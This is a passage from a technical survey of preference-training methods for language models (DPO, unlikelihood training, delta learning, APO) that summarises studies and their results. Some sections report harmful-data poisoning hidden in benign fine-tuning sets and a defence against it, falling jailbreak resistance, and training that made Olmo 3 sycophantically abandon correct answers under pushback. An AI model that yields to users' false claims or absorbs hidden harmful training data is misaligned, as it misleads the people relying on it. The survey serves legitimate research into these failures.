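For longer answers, the internal vectors at each position in the response matter too. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score that a developer can compute before training, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = ⟨H_chosen, H_rejected⟩ − ‖H_chosen‖²

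Here H is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over a response, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair as more similar. Models were trained on sets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the CHES ranking. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the ranking matched the amount of displacement perfectly, and training on pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. Similarity of wording, which earlier work had suggested as the cause of displacement, barely predicted it.

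This effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model marked which ones were refusals. A refusal was preferred over a harmful answer, and a separate reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

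Both models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair, like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", lowers the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of that probability goes to compliance. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers.

The remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response, to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO on human-labeled answers from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

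When the model follows contrasting prompts, the resulting pair of a careful reply and an openly harmful one should therefore be low-risk. RLCD's two permissive replies about stolen songs are the kind of pair to discard. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be benign there. Safety training is at greater risk because the alternative to one refusal can easily be a harmful answer.

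### When the rejected response is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland's work on fine-tuning dynamics describes another way displacement can happen, called the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why confidence in chosen responses eventually decays as DPO continues. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the 1% token. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's score rises the most. After one large step, the probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gained about eight percentage points, and less than one of those came from the penalized token. If the chosen response contains the 9% token at that position, the token's probability has fallen by about a third, even though the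 step penalized only the 1% token.

The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, and DPO makes it more unlikely with every step. DPO's sigmoid factor should eventually shrink enough to stop this, but it shrinks slowly. In the example with β = 0.1, the factor had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.31 when the sick-call reply was 22,000 times less likely. Reducing the factor to 0.01 would take a gap of 46 units of log-probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", whose gradient stays large and noisy even when the loss is small.

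A deliberately bad reply should be clearly different from the good one, but it should also be a reply that the model might plausibly write. A grotesquely toxic answer is clearly different, but a model that is already fairly safe is unlikely to write it. Such data probably suits base models better, because they still write harmful answers fairly often.

Interactions between pairs are another possible cause of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also raises the probability of answers similar to the chosen one. Through this "semantic spillover", the update from one pair affects related answers in others, and these updates can interfere with one another.

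Newer versions of the loss have not eliminated the problem. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis in which DPO tends to prioritise lowering the rejected response's probability and depends heavily on the SFT model it starts from, and proposes a two-level optimisation to address this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue, and uses ambiguous pairs as comparison signals instead of optimising a DPO loss on them. Anchored preference optimization and bidirectional negative feedback are further attempts to control how each response's probability changes.

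There is still a case for keeping the rejected response. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of DPO that raises the probability of the chosen response from the part that lowers the probability of the rejected one. Early in training, the raising part drives most of the learning and the lowering part holds it back. Later the roles reverse. The lowering part had no clear influence on the final result for prompts like those in training, but it did influence how the model handled unfamiliar prompts late in training. The paper suggests that this may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. However, evidence about the course of training is less direct than a comparison of finished models.

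### Unlikelihood training and PT-ALIGN

Unlikelihood training penalizes each token of a bad answer separately, with the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to log p is p/(1 − p). When p is 0.9, the loss is 2.30 and the gradient is 9. When p is 0.01, both are about 0.01. The gradient therefore approaches zero as the bad token becomes unlikely, which should limit squeezing. If the loss were log p instead, the gradient would stay at 1 however unlikely the token became.

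In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) apply this loss to toxic answers that the model writes itself. Their method, PT-ALIGN, starts with ten safety domains, such as fraud and privacy violations, and fewer than 50 human annotations. The model divides the domains into topics and writes requests that invite harmful answers. It also expands two short human-written instructions into sets of rules, one for answering safely and one for answering as harmfully as possible, and then answers each request under both. LLaMA2-13B produced 16,020 requests this way, each with a safe and a toxic answer.

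The training loss adds ordinary SFT on the safe answer to unlikelihood training on the toxic one:

L = −Σ log p(safe token) − 0.4 · Σ log[1 − p(toxic token)]

The toxic sum starts at the first token where the two answers differ. If the practice-run and sick-call replies both began with "Before your presentation, you should", training would not penalize those words. Ordinary words later in the toxic answer still count as toxic, so the method is rather imprecise even though it works token by token.

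Xu and colleagues compared several training methods on the same data. The harm score comes from an automatic judge. The other two columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about which of two answers is more harmless or more helpful.

| Training of LLaMA2-13B | Harm score (lower is better) | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.14 | 81.36 |
| SFT on the safe answers only | 0.43 | 98.28 | 76.27 |
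| DPO | 1.12 | 77.59 | 79.66 |
| KTO | 0.44 | 89.66 | 77.97 |
| PT-ALIGN | 0.30 | 98.28 | 81.36 |

Most of the safety improvement came from the safe answers. SFT alone reduced harm by 1.78 points, and adding the toxic answers reduced it by another 0.13. The toxic answers also seem to have prevented a loss of helpfulness, but the percentages match a test of 59 questions, so SFT and PT-ALIGN would differ by only three answers. DPO did much worse than SFT on the same data, possibly because LLaMA2-13B is a base model and had not already learned to write the safe answers. DPO can reduce its loss by making the toxic answers less likely, without teaching the model to write the safe ones.

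PT-ALIGN lowered LLaMA2-13B's score by 0.5 points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and 0.8 on SocialQA, and raised it by 6.3 on TruthfulQA. MMLU scores changed little across eight models, by −0.9 to +0.1 points. The benchmark results don't include the model trained on safe answers alone, so they don't isolate the effect of the toxic answers.

### Harmful answers without safe counterparts

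In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) left out the safe answers. They fine-tuned base models on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of them about safety, mixed with up to 1,000 harmful answers that the same models had produced after plain instruction tuning. The loss trained the models to imitate the ordinary answers and penalized the harmful ones, so the models still had plenty of good text to learn from.

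One study tested two penalties on harmful answers. The simpler was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole harmful answer. The other pushed the average embedding of the model's predicted next tokens away from the embedding of the harmful token at each position, so near-synonyms of a harmful word also lost probability. With 1,000 harmful answers, both penalties made Llama 7B's responses to 518 toxic prompts safe according to OpenAI's moderation tool. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was 78.4% with the likelihood penalty and 78.8% with the embedding penalty, compared with 78.3% for plain supervised fine-tuning.

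On one of the four safety tests, Llama 7B gave 70 harmful responses after training on 100 safe answers written by a stronger model. After training on 100 harmful answers instead, it gave 42 with the likelihood penalty and 5 with the embedding penalty. On the other three tests, it gave few harmful responses with any of the methods, and the likelihood penalty did slightly worse than training on safe answers on two of them. A model can evidently learn more from a harmful example than from a safe one, but the result depends heavily on the form of the penalty.

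Models trained without safe refusals still refused too often. As they became safer, they also refused more harmless questions, such as "How to kill a Python process?", and this trade-off followed the same curve as in models trained on safe answers. Lu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding harmless prompts to contrast with the harmful ones. They took toxic words from the harmful prompts and generated 3,335 harmless prompts containing the same words. Mixtral 8x7B, which rarely refused such prompts, wrote helpful answers to them.

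Adding the new examples made Llama 7B less safe with either penalty. When Lu and colleagues increased the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model began to answer in languages other than English. They attribute the damage to training on text generated by a language model.

That explanation seems incomplete, because the 20,000 ordinary examples came from Alpaca, which is also largely machine-generated, and caused no such damage. The new data also outnumbered the harmful answers by more than three to one and taught the model to comply with prompts full of alarming words. This may have weakened the safety training, and a larger penalty would then have pushed probability away from the harmful answers without specifying where to move it. Lu and colleagues did not run tests that could distinguish these explanations, such as training with human-written answers or fewer added prompts.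 Their result shows that adding contrastive data to a working recipe can ruin it, but not that pairs of good and bad answers are harmful, since the contrast here was between prompts.

### D2O and human-marked negatives

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) discard the chosen responses from an existing human preference dataset because, in their analysis, these were often hardly less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic themselves. When they fine-tuned the instruction-following model Alpaca on the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, its harmfulness score fell from 1.36 to −0.35, but its MMLU score also fell, from 38.61 to 33.20.

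Removing the chosen response from the DPO loss leaves only an instruction to make the rejected one less likely. A model can obey this by forgetting how to write, a failure that Duan and colleagues call catastrophic unlearning. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), therefore replaces the missing chosen response with the average of K responses that the model generates itself:

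L = −log sigmoid((β/K) · Σ log[π(yᵢ)/π₋(yᵢ)] − α · log[π(rejected)/π₊(rejected)])

The yᵢ are the self-generated responses, α and β are weights, π₋ is a more harmful reference model (such as the original model), and π₊ is a less harmful one (such as the model from the previous round of training). Averaging over the generated responses reduces the damage if one of them is harmful.

The self-generated responses mainly limit how much the model changes. If they all came from the current model, raising their log-probabilities would have no effect on average, because the updates from likely and unlikely responses would cancel out. D2O samples them at different stages of training, so training on them pulls the model back towards its earlier versions. Some are also generated from prompts with moral instructions, so the model learns to imitate responses that are better than its default ones, much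 as in context distillation.

Duan and colleagues report that D2O produced less harmful and more informative responses than strong baselines, with comparable generation quality and more stable training. D2O only partly reduces the labelling work, because people still have to mark the bad responses, about 14,000 in this case. However, recognising a harmful answer is easier than finding or writing an ideal one.

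### One good answer against sixteen others

Self-Contrast builds preference pairs from SFT data without needing labeled bad answers. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) first train a model by SFT, then use it to generate 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. An embedding model measures how similar each answer is to the SFT target, and the method discards the most similar answers because they may also be good. On their two general datasets, it keeps only the least similar quarter. DPO then trains on up to 16 pairs per prompt, each with the SFT target as the chosen response and one of the remaining answers as the rejected response.

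The argument for using so many negatives is that they reduce randomness in the training gradient. Good answers to a prompt tend to resemble one another, while bad ones can be bad in many ways, so most of that randomness comes from the bad side. Suppose the gradient from rejected answers has three times the standard deviation of the gradient from chosen ones, and the two are independent. One pair then has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 in units of the chosen side's variance, and one target with m negatives has a variance of 1 + 9/m. As m grows, this approaches 1, the same variance as averaging ten ordinary pairs. It can't fall below 1 because the variance from the single target remains. The calculation also assumes that the generated negatives are typical bad answers.

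The experiments used Mistral-7B. MT-Bench rates conversational answers out of ten, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last three columns show results for models trained on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers. SPIN, an earlier method, uses one random, unfiltered answer from the model as the rejected response.

| Training | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | MT-Bench | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
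| SFT | 40.02 | 6.78 | 41.2 | 59.2 |
| DPO on labeled pairs | 80.74 | 7.22 | 46.7 | 59.7 |
| SPIN | 78.53 | 7.06 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 82.26 | 7.28 | 47.5 | 59.2 |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 83.72 | 7.39 | 47.9 | 59.7 |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 85.45 | 7.41 | 46.6 | 59.2 |

Self-Contrast beat DPO trained on labeled pairs even when Self-Contrast used only one negative, and adding more negatives brought smaller gains. Accuracy did not fall on Nectar. On UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues without rankings, 16 negatives raised the MT-Bench score from 5.90 to 6.87, but GSM8K fell from 38.7% to 38.2% and MMLU from 58.1% to 57.5%. DPO trained on labeled pairs reached 40.6% on GSM8K and 58.6% on MMLU, so the labels may have carried some information about correctness that dissimilarity to a target does not.

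Some of the "feedback-free" experiments with Self-Contrast still relied on preference judgments, because the SFT targets were the responses people had chosen in HH-RLHF and the top-ranked answers in Nectar. UltraChat is the fairer test of how the method works without preference data. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the SFT model is the starting point for Self-Contrast and did not get further training on the targets. The rejected responses are the model's ordinary answers, most of them presumably not misaligned, so Self-Contrast is stronger evidence for contrastive training in general than for training on deliberately harmful examples.

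### Using an unsafe model to find harmful tokens

A model trained on misaligned examples can also help detect harmful training data. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, consider a company that fine-tunes a safe model on someone else's data. An attacker can hide a harmful question and answer inside an otherwise useful example, such as a set of mathematics problems, and filters that judge whole examples often miss it. The paper's defence, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), sets how much the model learns from each token.

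It compares two reference models. One is the original safe model, and the other is a copy fine-tuned for one pass on up to 2,500 harmful responses. The two give similar probabilities to ordinary text, but the unsafe copy gives much higher ones to harmful text. For each token in the training data, DR-SFT computes

η = 1 − 4 · min[0.5, p_safe/(p_safe + p_unsafe)]

and, at the setting used in the experiments, multiplies the usual SFT gradient by roughly (1 − η)/2. If both models give a token the same probability, η is −1 and the model learns it at the normal rate. If the safe model gives it 0.02 and the unsafe one 0.38, η is 0.8 and the model learns it at about a tenth of the normal rate. The multiplier never becomes negative, so DR-SFT only declines to learn harmful tokens and doesn't push them down. That avoids the question of where the displaced probability would go.

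When harmful examples from the PureBad dataset were hidden among GSM8K problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 42.2% of test requests after ordinary SFT and 1.3% after DR-SFT. Its GSM8K score was 38.1% after DR-SFT, compared with 40.6% after ordinary SFT. The defence was less complete for other models. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 81.2% to 33.3%, and in one test with Gemma-3-4B-IT, where the harmful text was hidden in a summarisation dataset, it fell only from 90.0% to 75.4%.

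The unsafe copy needs little data. An and colleagues varied the number of harmful responses used to train it, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on openly harmful examples from BeaverTails. Attack success was 14.3% with 2,500 responses, 14.5% with 1,000 and 15.1% with 500, but rose to 19.8% with 250, compared with 62.5% for ordinary SFT. Small datasets may work less well against other kinds of harm, because the responses came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers many of the same kinds as BeaverTails. An and colleagues warn that the defence can fail on kinds of harm the unsafe copy has not learned, because the two reference models then give nearly the same probabilities.

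## What the two responses in a pair should differ in

Preference training can teach a model any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, whether in honesty, length or formality. Several studies have therefore looked at how good the two responses need to be and which differences between them the model learns.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the "delta", can be enough to improve a model, even when neither response is better than what the model already writes. Imitating the chosen response would then be useless or harmful, but preference training could still teach the model to write better responses than the chosen one.

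Their first test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers from many models. They removed all answers from models rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the remaining data. DPO on the pairs slightly raised both models' averages on eight benchmarks, but SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered them substantially. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 63.9 and scored 64.5 after DPO or 56.1 after SFT. The 3B model started at 57.8 and scored 59.0 after DPO or 54.0 after SFT.

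In the second test, "quality" simply meant the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 of them.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
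| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 3 | 6.1 |

The model wrote fewer headings after it was trained to imitate answers with three headings, but far more after it was trained to prefer those answers to ones with two. This increase was not a general effect of DPO, since it disappeared when both answers had the same number of headings and became a decrease when the preference labels were reversed (last two rows).

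A related experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model from the same family, so the training data contained no answer better than the 8B model could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

The third test used a full post-training recipe. Tülu 3, an openly documented 8B model, got its preference data from large models, with GPT-4o scoring the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They counted the larger model's answer as better without having anyone judge the pairs. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data,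 although Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the average by 2.1 points, although the 1.5B model scored 11.4 points below the SFT model.

Model size was a decent preference label, agreeing with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Geng and colleagues also trained on responses from all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Benchmark gains grew with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale and then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as those of the model being trained. This qualifies the conclusion of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers.

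### Why two misleading teachers can still help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each input one of two labels. An input is a point in d-dimensional space, and a model is a direction in that space. The model answers "1" when the input lies within 90 degrees of its direction and "0" otherwise. One direction, θ*, gives the true labels. If inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*:

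accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

Two teacher models label every input. Training raises the student's probability of the chosen teacher's label and lowers its probability of the rejected teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the direction

θ_chosen/‖θ_chosen‖ − θ_rejected/‖θ_rejected‖

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the truth points along (1, 0). The chosen teacher is (−0.28, 0.96), which is 106° from the truth, so it is right 41% of the time. The rejected teacher is (−0.8, 0.6), which is 143° away and right 20% of the time. Both are worse than guessing, and a student that imitated either for long enough would be too. But the chosen teacher minus the rejected one is (0.52, 0.36), which is 35° from the truth. A student at (0.8, −0.6) starts with 80% accuracy. Adding this difference once moves it to (1.32,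 −0.24), which is 10° from the truth and 94% accurate.

This works because the teachers disagree on only about 20% of inputs, and the chosen teacher is right on all of those. Whenever the chosen teacher is wrong, the rejected teacher makes the same mistake, so those inputs don't affect training.

The same teachers can also make a student worse. A student at (0.96, 0.28) is 91% accurate, but it already errs in the direction in which the teachers' difference is slanted. After one step it is at (1.48, 0.64) and 87% accurate. The general condition for improvement is

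(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · s > 0

Here α is the cosine of the angle between a model and the truth, with subscripts for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. The term s measures how closely the error in the teachers' difference lines up with the student's error. The left side is 0.36 for the first student and −0.06 for the second.

In a space with many dimensions, two random errors are almost at right angles, so s is usually small. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

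The proof makes strong assumptions. The true labels follow an exact linear rule, the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, and the loss lacks the sigmoid that makes DPO's steps shrink. Training also has to stop in time, because with unlimited steps the first student in the example would pass the true direction and end up 35° beyond it, with 81% accuracy. The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are random, which fits language models least. Models learn from overlapping text and probably share many mistakes. Larger models may also have faults that smaller ones lack, and training on the difference would then strengthen those faults along with the abilities.

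### Overshooting, and gaps that point the wrong way

Training can also overshoot. In the heading test, no answer in the successful pairs had more than three headings, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. SFT on nine-heading answers overshot too, so the problem isn't unique to preference pairs. But SFT examples show the model the intended amount, while a pair only indicates a direction. If the chosen replies are always slightly more cautious than the rejected ones, the model could end up refusing almost everything. Without a test designed for it, a developer might not notice excessive caution or warmth, which are harder to measure than the number of headings.

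The Tülu recipe has a different weakness, which is that its pairs differ in model strength, and a stronger model doesn't necessarily behave better. Geng and colleagues report results on six safety benchmarks in an appendix. Three test whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and three whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Higher scores are better in every column.

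| Training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 11 task benchmarks | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The recipe with the highest task score made the model easiest to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because the preferred responses came from Qwen 3B, which resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen 1.5B, the source of the rejected responses (57.6 against 71.1). But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 against 74.4), and training on that pair also lowered resistance, by eight points. Their other suggestion, that the Tülu 3 prompts rarely bring out useful differences in safety, fits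 the results as a whole better. The effect on alignment was mixed, since the recipe with the highest task score also raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 46.8 to 57.7.

### Olmo 3 and unintended sycophancy

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers of this open model adopted delta learning after they tried to modernise their older preference data by using better models to write the responses. This gained nothing, probably because both responses in a pair were now good and no longer differed enough. Their final DPO data for the 7B model had 125,000 pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. It also had 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, with attention to the gap between them, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The first two kinds of pairs improved different benchmarks,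 and combining them gave the best overall results. Qwen3-32B is presumably stronger than the 7B model being trained, so Olmo 3 uses the labelling shortcut more than the idea that weak responses are enough.

This shortcut had the side effect of making Olmo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, pushed back with messages such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on the delta pairs alone gave 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

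The difference between the two teachers predicts this result. Under the same pushback, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with other pairs of teachers, and the log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

A person reading the data would not have noticed the problem. Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn, and only 11 contained a factual correction by the user, none of which was followed by sycophantic agreement. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the rejected response about 89% of the time, so these pairs favoured disagreement. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy, and training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect. The tendency must therefore come from small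 contributions by a very large number of ordinary-looking responses.

Six other contrastive objectives, including KTO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses increased sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did. The contrast itself is therefore part of the cause, and it also produced the benchmark gains in Geng and colleagues' experiments. A developer should measure how the models that wrote the pairs behave, because reading individual pairs is a poor check on such data. The reversed labels suggest that a developer could also choose the two models for a difference in alignment. The difficulty is finding two models where the one with more of the desired trait, whose answers would be preferred, is not also the less able one.

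### When authorship predicts the label

Sycophancy is hard to see in the text, but many other differences between two models are obvious. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider features that have nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, such a feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

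1/2 + 1/2 · |p_chosen − p_rejected|

where p is the share of each model's responses that have the feature. If the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, a classifier that looks only for bullet points is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the chosen model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the two gaps may cancel in the total, but a model can still exploit each one separately.

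Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting features, excluding length, of answers to school mathematics problems. Given a random chosen response and a random rejected one, it ranked the chosen one higher 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. When they trained OLMo-2-1B-SFT on data from many models with a judge's labels, its average on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. With data from single pairs of models, the average change was −0.14 points. Across their experiments, models trained on data from a single pair separated the chosen and rejected responses much more accurately during training but did worse on the benchmarks. These models evidently learned to predict the labels without learning much about quality.

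This is hard to reconcile with the success of the Tülu recipe. Differences in length may partly explain it. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), whereas in 82% of Curci and colleagues' pairs, the chosen response from Qwen3-4B was longer than the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. But responses from pairs of OLMo 2 models also gave poor results, even though they barely differed in length. The two groups also mostly trained different models. For now, it is safest to assume that delta learning depends heavily on the models involved.

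Using more models to write the responses weakened the shortcut. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew each pair from two different tiers, so a mid-tier model could write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected one in another. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma-2-2B-IT, though Mistral-7B-Instruct did not improve. All the gains were still well below those from judged data.

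An earlier study of safety training seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, once with each source of responses they compared. They then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge how many it fully complied with. The figures below are averages over the six models.

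| Source of the pairs | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Response chosen by people over the model's own | 57 |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55 |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54 |
| Best and worst from six similar models, picked by a reward model | 28 |
| Original human-labeled pairs | 26 |
| Best and worst from eleven models, picked by a reward model | 22 |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses, picked by a reward model | 14 |

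The number of models that write the responses matters less than whether authorship reveals the label. In the worst datasets, the chosen response is always another author's and the rejected one is always the model's own, so authorship reveals the label completely. When the model writes both responses, authorship doesn't predict the label. This is consistent with Curci and colleagues' result, since their mixture of models also made authorship a poorer guide to the label.

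Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues instead of safety. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. The researchers could not identify these cues, however. In one test, attack success was 51% before any correction, 49% after matching the responses for length, 60% after removing formatting artefacts, and 53% after matching the responses for relevance to the prompt.

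Wrong labels may explain part of the failure. All six models already had some safety training, so some of their own responses were probably good refusals. The worst three datasets labeled these refusals as rejected anyway, so DPO made them less likely. Letting a reward model choose from a mixed pool cut attack success by more than half, which fits this explanation. The smaller gap between the mixed pools and the model's own responses is a better estimate of the harm from mixing authors.

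Averages on five general benchmarks were nearly the same for all the datasets, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to avoid the GPT-4o pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.58.

### Revising one response instead of writing two

Another way to limit irrelevant differences is to make one response by changing the other as little as possible. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The rejected response is the answer that the model in training gives to a prompt. The chosen response is a stronger model's revision of that answer, which improves its clarity, correctness and engagement while keeping the rest. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that two of the five restaurants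 in a table were in Paris, and GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three and kept the outline of the answer. RLCD's advice to make the two prompts look alike is also meant to limit irrelevant differences.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The two responses in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their tokens on average, compared with 39% for two separate Llama answers and 24% for a Llama answer and a new GPT-4-turbo answer. The revisions were therefore less minimal than the example suggests. CLAIR reduces the differences in style, but authorship is still linked to the label because GPT-4-turbo contributed to every chosen response.

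Revision could also be used to make a good answer worse. A model could rewrite the reply that suggests a practice run to recommend faking an illness instead, changing only the advice and keeping the same tone and length. The pair would isolate the dishonesty much better than two separately written replies. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested only revisions that improve an answer, so it is unclear how well deliberately worsening one would work.

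### Choosing which way the probabilities move

Even a well-matched pair does not indicate whether the chosen response is better than what the model would write anyway. If it is better, training should make it more likely. If it is worse, making it more likely could harm the model, although moving away from the rejected response may still help. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore introduced anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify the direction in which each probability should move. They tested two versions:

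APO-zero = −sigmoid(r_chosen) + sigmoid(r_rejected)

APO-down = sigmoid(r_chosen) − sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is DPO's implied reward, which starts at zero. APO-zero raises r for the chosen response and lowers it for the rejected one. APO-down lowers r for both, but more for the rejected one.

APO-zero keeps pushing the chosen response up after the rejected one has become rare, whereas DPO then pushes it only weakly. Suppose the chosen response is still at r = 0 and the rejected one has fallen to r = −3. DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.047. APO-zero gives the rejected response a weight of 0.045 but pushes the chosen one up with a weight of 0.25. APO-down pushes the chosen response down with a weight of about 0.2.

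D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 epochs on each dataset and tested it after every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before this training. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over the 18 checkpoints, on the June 2024 version of the test.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
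| CLAIR revisions | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Two answers by Llama, judged by GPT-4-turbo | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Two answers by other models, with existing judge labels | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| New GPT-4-turbo answer over Llama's answer | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

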